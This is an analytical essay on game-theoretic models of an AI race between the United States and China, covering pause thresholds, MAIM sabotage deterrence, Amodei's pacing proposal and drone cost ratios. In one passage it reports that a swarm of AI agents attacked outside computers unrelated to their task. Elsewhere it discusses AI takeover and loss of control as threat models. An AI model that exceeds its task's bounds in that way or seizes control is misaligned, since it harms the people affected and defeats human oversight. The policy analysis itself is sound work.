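If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability P = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), which rises from one half at parity towards certainty as the gap Δ widens. A state that races while its rival pauses gets a boost of 0.15, equal to the safety it gives up. This formula depends on the difference between the two sides, whereas the arms model above depends on their ratio. Hirshleifer pointed out in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* (1989) that economists usually assumed the ratio, although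 the difference was an equally possible choice.

A state's expected payoff is then

P(win) × [s_own − (1 − s_own)C] + P(lose) × [s_rival(1 − W) − (1 − s_rival)C]

The first half covers the cases where the state wins, safely or with a disaster. The second half covers the cases where the rival wins. The same C appears in both because a disaster harms the loser as much as the winner.

Setting the payoff from racing equal to the payoff from pausing gives the value of C above which a state prefers to pause. Each state has two such thresholds, one for when its rival pauses and one for when its rival races. Write B for (1 − s)/σ and Q for the state's chance of losing if both make the same choice. The thresholds are

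if the rival pauses: C = W/(1 − s) × (1 − e^(−B)) × Q − 1

if the rival races: C = sW/(1 − s) × (e^B − 1) × Q − 1

With s = 0.85, σ = 0.1 and W = 1, B is 1.5 and the formulas simplify to 5.18Q − 1 and 19.73Q − 1. The leader and the challenger then differ only in Q.

| | Either state at parity | Leader, gap of 0.2 | Challenger, gap of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of losing an even contest, Q | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
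| Pauses beside a pausing rival if C exceeds | 1.59 | −0.38 | 3.56 |
| Pauses against a racing rival if C exceeds | 8.86 | 1.35 | 16.38 |

At parity, if C is below 1.59, each state races whatever the other does. Roussel and colleagues call this Preemption. If C is between 1.59 and 8.86, which they call Trust, each state prefers to do whatever the other does. A mutual pause and a mutual race are then both stable, meaning that neither state could do better by changing its own choice alone. If C is above 8.86, which they call Safe Harmony, a mutual pause is the only stable outcome.

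With a gap of 0.2, both still race if C is below 1.35. Between 1.35 and 3.56, the leader pauses and the challenger races, which the authors call Subversion. Above 3.56, both pause. The challenger would still race if the leader did, until C passed 16.38, but the leader has too much to fear to race once C is above 3.56.

### Why a lead helps the leader wait

The leader and the challenger gain very different amounts from cutting corners. With a gap of 0.2, the leader wins 88% of the time if both pause. Racing against a pausing challenger would raise that to 97%, but 15% of those wins would end in disaster. The leader's chance of winning safely would fall to about 83%, so it prefers a mutual pause even if a disaster is no worse than defeat. That explains the negative threshold in the table.

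The challenger wins 12% of the time if both sides pause and 38% of the time if it races while the leader pauses. Most of those extra wins come without a disaster, and the challenger would probably lose if it paused, so it accepts the risk unless a disaster would be more than three and a half times as bad as winning is good.

A lead can therefore help or hinder a mutual pause, depending on C. It lowers the C at which a mutual pause becomes the only stable outcome from 8.86 to 3.56. But if C is 2 or 3, a distant challenger would break a mutual pause that two equal states could keep if they trusted each other. Subversion appears only when the lead is fairly large. With these settings, the gap must exceed 0.13, the point at which the leader would win an even contest about 79% of the time.

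In that world, the leader holds back out of self-interest. If C is 2 and the challenger races, the leader's expected payoff is 0.51 if it pauses and 0.45 if it races too. Pausing lowers its chance of winning but cuts the overall risk of disaster from 15% to under 6%, because the leader is still the more likely winner and now wins safely. The leader would much prefer that both pause, which would give it 0.88. But the challenger gets 0.21 if it races while the leader pauses and only 0.12 if both pause, so it benefits from the leader's caution.

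All these figures depend on the settings. If W falls from 1 to 0.7, the challenger stops racing against a paused leader at a C of 2.19 instead of 3.56. A state's estimate of the winner's gain therefore matters nearly as much as its estimate of the danger. If racing carries only a 5% risk of disaster, the challenger keeps racing until C reaches 5.93, even though cutting corners gives it a smaller boost in this case.

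Doubling σ to 0.2 lowers the same threshold to 1.57. σ measures how much luck decides the winner. When luck matters more, cutting corners improves a state's chances less, which is a good reason to be careful. Roussel and colleagues instead take the lower threshold as a sign that doubt about whether superintelligence is possible encourages restraint. But their formula doesn't include that doubt, because the two states' chances of winning always add up to one, so one of them always builds it.

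### How high C is

The paper accepts that there currently seems to be little room for a moratorium, but argues that the room is growing because people increasingly see loss of control as a serious danger. It cites a 2023 open letter signed by more than 30,000 people, a poll in which 61% of Americans saw AI as a risk to humanity, and President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI safety. It also cites the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries voiced concern about catastrophic risks from frontier AI.

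This shows that worry has spread, but not that any government's C is above 1.35, let alone 3.56. Official concern can also fall, as it did when President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The hardest part of the problem is the challenger. In Subversion the leader already pauses, and the race continues because the challenger isn't frightened enough. American polls are weak evidence of how the Chinese leadership compares a disaster with a victory.

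### Prisoner's dilemma or trust game

People who say that the leader must race often have in mind a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither defected. Roussel and colleagues cite the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, which answered the 2025 call for a ban by pointing to Alibaba. The Chinese company's chief executive had announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with investments of over $53 billion. If China will continue regardless, an American pause gives it the lead.

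In a trust game, each player prefers to cooperate as long as the other does. The usual example is the stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag together, but each will settle for a rabbit if he thinks the other will leave. Both sides racing is still a stable outcome, so the danger remains. But neither side has to be forced to keep an agreement once it is sure the other will keep it, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each would cheat even if it trusted the other completely.

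Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, give a simple condition for telling the two games apart. Writing for the research organization RAND, they model two identical countries that either develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) at a steady pace or accelerate by neglecting safety. The first to succeed gets A and the other gets B. A steady country has a chance x, below one half, of beating an accelerating one. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

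(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

and a trust game if the inequality runs the other way. With invented values of 10 for A, 2 for B and 0.2 for x, the left side is 2.4. Any shared cost below that produces a prisoner's dilemma, and any cost above it makes a stable agreement possible.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post, derives a similar condition in terms of the probability of doom. The race becomes a trust game when that probability reaches W/(W + D), where W is now how good winning is and D is how bad doom is. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10% risk is enough; if it is 99 times as bad, 1% is enough. This threshold doesn't depend on how bad it would be to lose to the other side, because it comes from comparing building alone with nobody building, and the rival wins in neither case. That is surprising, since fear of losing is the usual reason given for continuing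 the race. Fear of losing still matters in a trust game, because it makes a state quicker to race when it doubts its rival.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, also call the race a trust dilemma. They start from two beliefs that might motivate the United States to race: that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and that states put survival first. They argue that if these beliefs are true, a race raises the risk of great-power war and of loss of control, and would also undermine liberal democracy. The risk of war is a particular problem for a leader, because the more convinced its rival is that the winner will dominate, the more reason the rival has to attack before the leader finishes.

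In the RAND model and the forum post's model, mutual racing remains stable however bad the disaster is. Once the rival races, the risk exists whether or not the other side joins in, so holding back only loses the race. In Roussel and colleagues' model, by contrast, the risk depends on how careful the winner was, so a cautious state that wins anyway has prevented a disaster. Enough fear of disaster can therefore make a leader pause even against a racing rival. Whether this is realistic depends partly on what happens after somebody wins. If the loser can still build its own unsafe system, the leader's careful victory protects much less, and Roussel and colleagues list this among the things their model leaves out.

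### Races that take many rounds

Because real states choose more than once, Abraham and colleagues have their two countries choose repeatedly until AGI arrives, earning something from ordinary AI products along the way. With the same invented values and a shared cost of 1, a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma with a net temptation of 1.4. Suppose each country commits to one speed for the whole race. If AGI has a 50% chance of arriving in any round, cooperation is stable only if steady development earns over 1.4 more per round than accelerating alone. If the chance is 10%, an advantage of about 0.16 is enough.

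Cooperation is therefore easier when AGI seems far off, but it still requires steady development to earn a country more in the meantime than accelerating alone would. It may not, because a country that accelerates presumably has better products to sell, unless accidents cause a backlash. Even if accelerating alone earns more, two countries can sustain cooperation if each threatens to accelerate permanently once the other cheats. This works if AGI is distant enough, both countries earn more when both develop steadily than when both accelerate, and each can detect cheating.

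A later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), develops a series of such games. In the last one, risks such as misuse and proliferation accumulate over time, which could make cooperation on nonproliferation worthwhile.

### What a pause gives the leader

The moratorium in Roussel and colleagues' model is effectively a slower race in which both sides take every precaution. When both states pause with a gap of 0.2, the leader still wins 88% of the time, without risk. The leader unsurprisingly favors this arrangement, since it avoids the danger and can still win. A ban that stopped development would give the leader a very different outcome.

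*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* assumes that nobody builds or gains anything during a pause. A lead then has the opposite effect, and the side favored to win may prefer a mutual race to a mutual pause if the risk of doom is low. Suppose the favorite would win 88% of the time, losing is as bad as winning is good, and doom is nine times as bad as losing. The favorite then prefers the race for any risk of doom below about 7.8%. Two equally matched sides would prefer the pause at any risk above zero.

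Which of these is closer to the truth depends on what the leader already has. A small change to Roussel and colleagues' numbers shows how. Let a real freeze be worth v to a state, on the scale where a safe win is worth 1. If the state breaks the freeze while its rival stands still, it wins for certain, but with the usual 15% risk of disaster. It does so if

0.85 − 0.15C > v

A dominant power that is content with the present might have a v of 0.8 and would break the freeze only if C were below 0.33. A challenger that resents its position and has a v of 0.2 would break it at any C below 4.33. These values are invented, but the leader's v is higher because of the existing advantage that the argument says it has to protect. That difference remains even when a pause gives the leader nothing new.

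A leader that expects the challenger to overtake it anyway may race for the same reason that a challenger does. Its v is falling, and each year of the freeze is worth less than the last. This argument is probably the best reply to the view that dominant powers should favor restraint, but it depends on a forecast of relative decline, which race models do not include.

### Whether both sides fear the same disaster

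The results so far depend most on the assumption that C is the same for both states. A physical catastrophe might well strike both, but C measures how much worse a state considers disaster than a safe defeat. When W is 1, a safe win counts as 1, a safe defeat as 0, and a disaster as C below 0. A government that expects to fall if it loses the race may consider defeat almost as bad as disaster. Its C is then close to 0, even if it believes everything AI researchers say about the danger. This may be true of some rogue states, and of a challenger whose rulers think the leader wants to remove them.

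Each state's thresholds depend only on its own C, but an indifferent state, with a low C, can still draw a more frightened one into the race. Two equal states that each have a C of 5 can keep a mutual pause. If one has a C of 1 instead, it races whatever its rival does. The state at 5 then races as well, because it would pause against a racing rival only if its C were above 8.86.

With a gap of 0.2, the challenger's fear matters more than the leader's. If the leader's C is 5 and the challenger's is 2, the leader pauses and the challenger races. If the leader's C is only 1 and the challenger's is 5, each is willing to pause if the other does. A leader that wants a mutual pause would therefore do better to convince its challenger of the danger than to become more worried itself. Its warnings would have to be credible, because a leader has an interest in frightening its challenger out of the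 race.

Roussel and colleagues leave different beliefs about C to later work, and Abraham and colleagues do the same with unequal costs and benefits. This is a large omission if the question is who gains. The two countries in the RAND model are identical, so neither is a leader, and the preprint's leader and challenger differ only in their chance of winning.

The result changes again if a disaster harms only whoever took the risk. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, model developers who copy whichever strategy has been doing well. An unsafe developer that has an accident loses its winnings, and its competitors lose nothing. If ignoring safety makes development 50% faster and the final prize is large, everyone would be better off with safe development once the risk of an accident passes 33%, but unsafe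 developers predominate until it passes 78%. Losing one's winnings is a mild penalty compared with a C of 3 or 5, so the risk of an accident must be much higher to have the same effect.

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), an early and influential model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, has a similar limit. In it, several teams choose how much safety to give up for speed, and competition leads them to skimp on it. Roussel and colleagues note that the model does not allow a disaster to do more harm than winning does good. Two worlds in the preprint, Safe Harmony and Preemption, match the 2016 paper's results. Two others, Trust and Subversion, appear when the choice is simply to race or pause and a disaster can be worse than defeat.

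### What each side can see of the other

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that information can make a race more dangerous, because knowing that a rival is close behind gives a team a reason to cut corners. Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager (2024) studied the same problem for states that are unsure of each other's capabilities. Roussel and colleagues cite that study to support two of their own results, that the temptation to cut corners is greatest when rivals are nearly even and that restraint is easier when winning brings a smaller advantage.

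A recent model gives the opposite result on secrecy. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for AI developers to slow down so that safety research could catch up. Later that month Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, asked whether two profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government forcing them to. They think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

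In one model, safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed, and each firm chooses how fast to develop its AI. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of what is safe, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Pacing means keeping AI development level with safety knowledge. Whether the firms pace or race depends on the effective rate of disaster, which summarizes how dangerous racing is. Suppose safety advances at half the firms' maximum speed, and a firm's own progress affects its profits twice as strongly as its rival's progress does. The firms then can't sustain pacing if the effective rate is below 0.5. Between 0.5 and 1, both pacing and racing are stable, as in a trust game. Above 1, pacing is still stable, but both firms always racing is not. Faster progress in safety lowers both cutoffs.

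In the pacing equilibrium, the follower always races until it catches up, and the leader waits for it if safety is not too far behind. The leader waits only because it expects the follower to slow down once they are level. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the leader faces a rival that will never slow down. Waiting earns the leader 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, and racing at once earns 0.3448. The gap is tiny, but a purely self-interested leader would still race.

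Hidden progress makes pacing harder. Fudenberg and Koh let each firm develop an AI model internally for some time before its rival can observe it. A firm that secretly breaks the pause can build a lead during this lag, and a longer lag allows a bigger lead. At intermediate levels of risk, pacing survives only if the lag is short enough. If we apply their formula with a constant rate of disaster, the cutoffs above and a discount rate of 3, the maximum lag is about 0.61 of the formal model's time units when the disaster rate is 0.9, and about 0.09 when it is 0.6. Lowering the disaster rate by a third therefore shortens the maximum lag by a factor of about seven.

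This does not really contradict the 2016 finding. Armstrong and his co-authors had teams choose their level of safety once, so a team that learned of a close rival could only respond by taking more risk. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to each other during the race, and a firm that sees its rival break the pause can punish it by racing too. Knowing how close a rival is may be harmful, but an agreement holds because each firm can see whether the other is keeping it. An inspection that shows whether a rival is keeping the agreement would usually also reveal how close it is.

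For states the lag could be much longer than for firms, because a government that wants AI for its armed forces or intelligence services never has to sell it. A firm has to release its model to earn money from it, and the release shows competitors roughly how far the firm has got.

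## How much the winner of an AI race would gain

In the previous section's models, whether the leader should race depends on the value assigned to winning. In the earlier test with invented numbers, the leader held back when the weapon was worth 10 to it, but raced for a decisive strategic advantage worth 100. People who want the United States to race usually have the larger gain in mind.

### The case for racing

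In *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner made an early and influential case that superintelligence would bring a decisive economic and military advantage. He thought China could still build it first, and wrote that in such a race "the free world's very survival will be at stake".

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, quote that passage as the essence of a view they reject. They break the view into four assumptions: AGI is feasible soon; a state gains a decisive strategic advantage if it controls AGI and its competitors do not; every other country's security then depends on which state gains that advantage; and some other country is already racing or probably will.

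The second assumption is easier to believe if AI can speed up AI research. Suppose the leader is six months ahead when its systems become good enough to make research ten times as fast. By the time the challenger reaches the same point, the leader has made five years of progress at the old speed, so the gap between the two sides' systems is ten times as large. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, oppose racing but cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers that makes such speeds more plausible. More than half thought there was at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

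To illustrate the racers' view, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give a state 4 points if it races alone, 3 if nobody races, 2 if both race and 0 if it alone holds back. Only the order of these numbers matters. It makes the race a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would do better if neither raced. On this view, a leader that pauses gets the worst outcome if its challenger keeps racing.

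Some US officials have defended the case since 2025. The Trump administration put "Winning the Race" in the title of its AI plan. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said that the United States was only six to nine months ahead of China and that "every month counts", as quoted in 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that nothing else would matter if China took the lead, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*. The partisan newsletter Dossier adds in *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty* that nobody could inspect AI companies across China, so an agreement to slow down would in practice slow only the United States.

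The point about inspection is serious. But these later defenders mostly take for granted how much the winner would gain, and Aschenbrenner's essays remain the fuller argument.

### From better models to military power

A country with the best AI does not automatically have the best armed forces, let alone forces that can overpower a nuclear state. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two levels of advantage. The lower level, subnuclear dominance, would let a state subdue its adversaries in most conflicts without disturbing nuclear deterrence. It might come from a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure, or from much better drones. The higher level, a strategic monopoly, would upend the nuclear balance and leave rivals at the winner's mercy. To gain one, the winner would have to find its rivals' submarines and mobile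 missile launchers, or build a missile defence good enough to stop retaliation.

Only a strategic monopoly would give the winner a decisive strategic advantage over China or Russia. Subnuclear dominance would still be very useful, for instance in a war over a third country, but a loser with working nuclear missiles could refuse any demand that threatened its survival.

The higher level is also much harder to reach. A defence that stopped 99% of 200 warheads would let two through, enough to destroy two cities. According to Rendall and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could thwart attempts to disarm a nuclear state, and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. Other sceptics point out that even the best ideas still have to go through procurement and production.

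That delay matters more for some weapons than for others. A cyberweapon is software and could be ready almost at once. Missile interceptors and undersea sensors need factories, tests and years of deployment, much of it visible to the rival. So the winner would probably reach subnuclear dominance first and a strategic monopoly only later, if at all. One worrying exception is that an AI system might locate submarines or launchers from data that satellites and sensors already collect, which would need little new hardware.

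Rendall and colleagues are less confident than Fearon. They think that people who speculate about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. That's a fair point, so nobody can rule out the larger prize. But a government should have better evidence than that before it accepts a serious risk of disaster to pursue the prize.

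### How long the winner would stay ahead

In the example above, the leader is ahead by five years of normal progress, but the challenger will have the leader's current AI in six months. If the leader needs two years to build a missile defence, the challenger will have that AI for the last eighteen months of construction and can use it to design countermeasures. The leader will have better AI by then, and its factories may be faster too. But a large lead in research could still produce only a modest lead in weapons.

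Espionage could shorten the lead further. Training a frontier model takes enormous resources, but anyone who steals the finished parameters can run the model without repeating the training. Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts expect spying to make any advantage short-lived.

The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, but this did not stop the Soviet Union from tightening its hold on eastern Europe, rejecting an American plan for international control of atomic energy, and blockading West Berlin. A superintelligence might be far more useful than the few dozen bombs in the early American arsenal, but a monopoly on it that lasted only a few years would still be worth little to a government that wasn't willing to use it.

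A winner could make its lead permanent by stopping the others from catching up, for example by destroying their data centres or taking control of their chip supply. Rendall and colleagues read Aschenbrenner as assuming that the United States would reach superintelligence without provoking an attack, and then either intimidate Beijing into accepting an American safety regime or disarm and overthrow the Chinese government with acceptable losses. They think this would be hard to achieve. A winner would also get the full benefit only if it were prepared to coerce or attack a nuclear power soon after winning.

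Losing is also less frightening if the lead is temporary. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a winner without a decisive strategic advantage could not dominate the losers, at least if they acted together, and that the losers might catch up in time. They would not call such a competition a race, because it has no finish line, just as nobody speaks of a GDP race.

### Whether rivals would wait

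If the winner of an AI race would gain a lot, a rival has reason to attack the leader before the leader wins, as Katzke and Futerman warn in *The Manhattan Trap*. The title refers to proposals for a national project on the scale of the one that built the atomic bomb, such as the "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI that a US congressional commission recommended in 2024. Such a project invites an attack if superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and there is much less reason to start one if it would not.

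States have gone to war to prevent a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, but Rendall and colleagues see several reasons to doubt that they would do so over AI. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. An attack might not eliminate the rival's AI programme. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war over research that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a government might take a similar risk if it saw that a rival's AI had begun to improve itself rapidly.

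Most of these doubts apply to the present. As the evidence for a decisive advantage grows stronger, fewer officials will dismiss it as science fiction, so the leader is in most danger of an attack when it is closest to winning. It cannot solve this problem by convincing everyone that the advantage is real, as advocates of racing try to do at home. Taiwan is another risk, because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and its status is already a likely cause of war between the two countries.

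### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe a form of deterrence based on the danger of attack. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side can attack without being destroyed in return. Under MAIM, any state that makes an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals might secretly degrade a training run, attack a data centre's computers, or bomb the data centre.

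Rivals have a motive to sabotage a state's superintelligence project because the superintelligence would threaten their survival if the state controlled it and endanger everyone if the state lost control. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that sabotage is easy enough that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) already describes the situation of the AI superpowers.

For this to work, each side must be able to see a dangerous project in time, able to stop it, and willing to act. Both sides also need a similar idea of what counts as a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that states announce in advance how they would escalate, place data centres far from cities, and let rivals see some of what happens inside the centres. They consider preparing a cyberattack on a data centre a well-defined technical task, but include setting thresholds and watching rival projects among the open-ended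 problems with no clean solution.

The comparison between MAIM and nuclear deterrence is weakest on timing and evidence. A country knows when a nuclear weapon has hit it and can hit back if enough of its missiles survive, but a saboteur under MAIM has to act before the harm occurs, on incomplete evidence. The New Indian Express observes that a data centre training its own successor looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes.

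Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks would be enough, and a physical strike would mean attacking a nuclear state. They cite critics such as Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, who wrote in 2025 that mutual sabotage "probably won't work". Rendall and colleagues also expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, which would leave a saboteur with no obvious target. MAIM is therefore most plausible while frontier AI needs a few enormous data centres. It also does nothing about terrorists, so Hendrycks and colleagues would rely on nonproliferation to deal with them.

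Sabotage doesn't have to be reliable to lower the value of racing. In the earlier test, the leader's large prize was 100, its price 1 and the existing advantage it stood to lose 12. Let p be the chance that a rival sabotages the bid, and L what the leader then loses besides the prize. The leader goes ahead if

100(1 − p) > 1 + pL + 12

If sabotage would wreck some data centres, making L 30, the leader goes ahead as long as p, the chance of sabotage, is below 67%. If sabotage would probably lead to war, making L 200, the leader goes ahead only if p is below 29%. Most of the deterrence comes from the threat of war. But the saboteur also has to fear that war, which makes it less likely to act and so lowers p.

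If MAIM works, bidding for dominance is no longer worthwhile, and the leader competes for smaller gains, such as better weapons and a stronger economy. Its existing lead then matters again, as in the original argument. If MAIM fails because nobody dares to carry out the threat, the winner still stands to gain a lot. If it fails because one side mistakes an ordinary project for a bid for dominance and attacks it, both countries may be much worse off than they would have been without MAIM.

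### Who the winner would be

A country can win the race and still not control the result, because the superintelligence could end up in charge. Rendall and colleagues consider this the main difference from earlier arms races, where the danger was losing to a rival or starting a war.

Even an obedient superintelligence would obey particular people, and whoever directed an American one would have power over other Americans as well as over China. This is why Katzke and Futerman worry for liberal democracy. Aschenbrenner feared that superintelligence could make a dictatorship permanent. Rendall and colleagues share that fear, but add that an American monopoly could also produce a dictator.

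Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five ways AI could kill at least 100 million people or do comparable harm. These are a takeover by AI with the wrong goals, deliberate misuse of obedient AI, preventive war, a series of smaller disruptions that ends in collapse, and a gradual transfer of power to machines as people rely on them more. The five rest on different assumptions, so rejecting one gives little reason to reject the others. If they were independent and each had a 5% chance, the chance of at least one would be about 23%. The risks are surely not independent, and nobody knows their size, but the winner of a race would face them along with everyone else.

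### Whether China is racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that racing may be justified against an opponent that is certain to race. They think such certainty is implausible, and that the leader's behaviour affects its opponent's, so a state that races because it expects a race can cause one.

Rendall and colleagues don't think China is clearly racing toward superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and China's public statements do not suggest a plan to get there first. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, who concluded that people tied to the United States had constructed and promoted almost all of the story that China has such a plan. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which benefit if the government fears falling behind. The United States has not consistently acted as if it were in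 a race either, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

This evidence casts doubt on the fourth assumption but can't disprove it. A secret government project would leave few public signs, and Alibaba's announced plan for superintelligence supports the assumption. China could also start racing later. The sensible response depends on how quickly the United States would notice that China was racing and whether it could speed up again, much as Walker's policy of waiting depended on Britain's shipyards.

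### A lead that buys time for safety

Many people who take the dangers of AI seriously still want the United States to stay ahead, because a state with a comfortable lead can slow down without losing it. Aschenbrenner argued that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". While AI was improving fastest, the leader could use part of its lead to work on alignment, which means making AI systems act as their developers intend. On this view, the fear of losing control of AI is a reason to race. Rendall and colleagues answer that a government might never use its lead this way, and that the Trump administration has shown little concern about alignment.

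In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that the spending start now. He had changed his mind about slowing down because AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computers unrelated to their task. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months.

His plan has three steps. First, AI companies would let outside evaluators work inside them with access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic immediately committed to this. Next, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with help from their governments. Finally, democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian states. The New Indian Express describes four levels of possible agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause.

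Amodei thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it well, though he does not want to stop training models. He saw little point in the pause that others proposed in 2023, because researchers could not learn much about the dangers of later models from the weak ones of the time. Supporters of racing similarly argue that alignment research needs advanced models to study and so gains little from delay. Amodei replies that models are now advanced enough to be worth studying for longer.

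Amodei also wants to keep China behind. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that he asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad. According to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, he also wants to stop Chinese companies from training their models on the outputs of American ones without permission. Some of these requests predate his call for a slowdown. Jones (2025), in *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance*, reported that Anthropic was already asking for tighter chip controls in March 2025. Anthropic competes with the Chinese firms that these measures would hold back, which is a reason to check the argument carefully, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

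### Whether the two aims fit together

If the United States slows down while China does not, the American lead shrinks. Chip controls can restore some of that lead by slowing China, so American companies don't have to speed up. Roussel and colleagues' model gives this some support. If the leader's capability gap doubles from 0.2 to 0.4, the challenger's chance of winning by racing alone falls from 38% to about 8%, so the leader can pause more safely. However, the challenger becomes slightly more willing to race, because it has even less to gain from a mutual pause.

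Amodei accepts that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, because otherwise Chinese projects will overtake them. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an estimate of about seven months for that lead. If that is right, the lead is too short for the slowdown of a year or two that Amodei wants, unless China slows down as well or the lead grows first.

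The lead may last longer than this arithmetic suggests. ChinaTalk argues that Chinese companies depend heavily on following American ones, so if American companies hold back new models for six months, Chinese companies go six months without new ones to learn from. But delaying releases doesn't slow development, because companies can keep building more powerful AI in private. Limits on computing power or automated research would slow it. ChinaTalk expects the United States to lose a good part of its lead under those limits, though probably not all of it.

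In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian doubts that Americans would ever agree that their lead was large enough to let them slow down. She asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Amodei himself wrote that the lead should be "as large as possible". Taken literally, that conflicts with slowing down, because every month of caution makes the lead smaller than it could have been. If American companies try to widen the lead by automating their own research, they will be doing what pacing is meant to restrain.

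The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, sees a similar conflict in Anthropic's strategy. The company tries to lead the industry so that other companies will copy its safety practices, but its success also pushes them to race toward superintelligence. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, admits that being ahead accelerates the field. He still considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

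The Chinese objection concerns the third step, coordination with China. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI and serve nobody's interest. *Global Times*, a state-run newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI and said that, behind its concern for global security, it was full of measures to contain China. The commerce ministry separately accused the United States of seeking to monopolize the AI industry.

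Beijing's objection to export controls has some substance, even though it has an obvious interest in buying chips and a government can object to the controls without wanting a safer world. Amodei is asking China to accept limits on AI while its rival keeps the better models and control over the best chips. France refused a similar bargain over submarines in 1921. NDTV notes that China could also retaliate by restricting exports of the rare earths that American manufacturers need for missiles and drones.

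Roussel and colleagues' model requires China to fear a disaster more, and The New Indian Express adds that a shortage of chips would not have that effect. Export controls have not prevented all cooperation, since Washington and Beijing agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. A slowdown that China would have to verify and make sacrifices for is much more to ask. The United States could offer to relax the controls in return for inspections, but it would give up part of the lead that was supposed to make its own slowdown safe. Amodei wrote in November that the United States should pursue coordination without relaxing export controls, which rules out that offer.

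## Whether cheap drones favour the weak or the rich

The claim that cheap weapons help weak states is easier to test than forecasts about superintelligence, which nobody can yet check against a war. Cheap drones have faced expensive defences in three recent conflicts: Russia's war in Ukraine, the attacks on shipping in the Red Sea, and the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026.

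Some observers concluded from the Iran war that drones let a weaker state hurt a much stronger one. Ferguson calls the idea that drone warfare inherently favours smaller countries "flatly wrong". He blames America's difficulties on its obsolete military, and expects mass drone warfare to favour countries with factories, data centres and training data.

### The cost-exchange ratio

The cost-exchange ratio is what the defender spends to stop an attack, divided by what the attacker spends to carry it out. At a ratio of 10, the defender spends ten dollars for each dollar the attacker spends.

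The usual example is the Shahed-136, an Iranian drone that flies into its target and explodes. The most widely used estimates of its price come from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. CSIS's *Drone Saturation* gives a range of $20,000 to $50,000, and its *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes* uses $35,000. A Patriot, the US Army's standard air-defence missile, costs about $4 million, according to Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates in Military Times' *Iran war has cost $38 billion, depleted two-thirds of US missile interceptors* (2026). American crews normally fire at least two missiles at each target, according to Oman Observer's *How Iran's low-tech drones have cost the US*. Two Patriots cost $8 million, about 229 times the $35,000 estimate for one Shahed.

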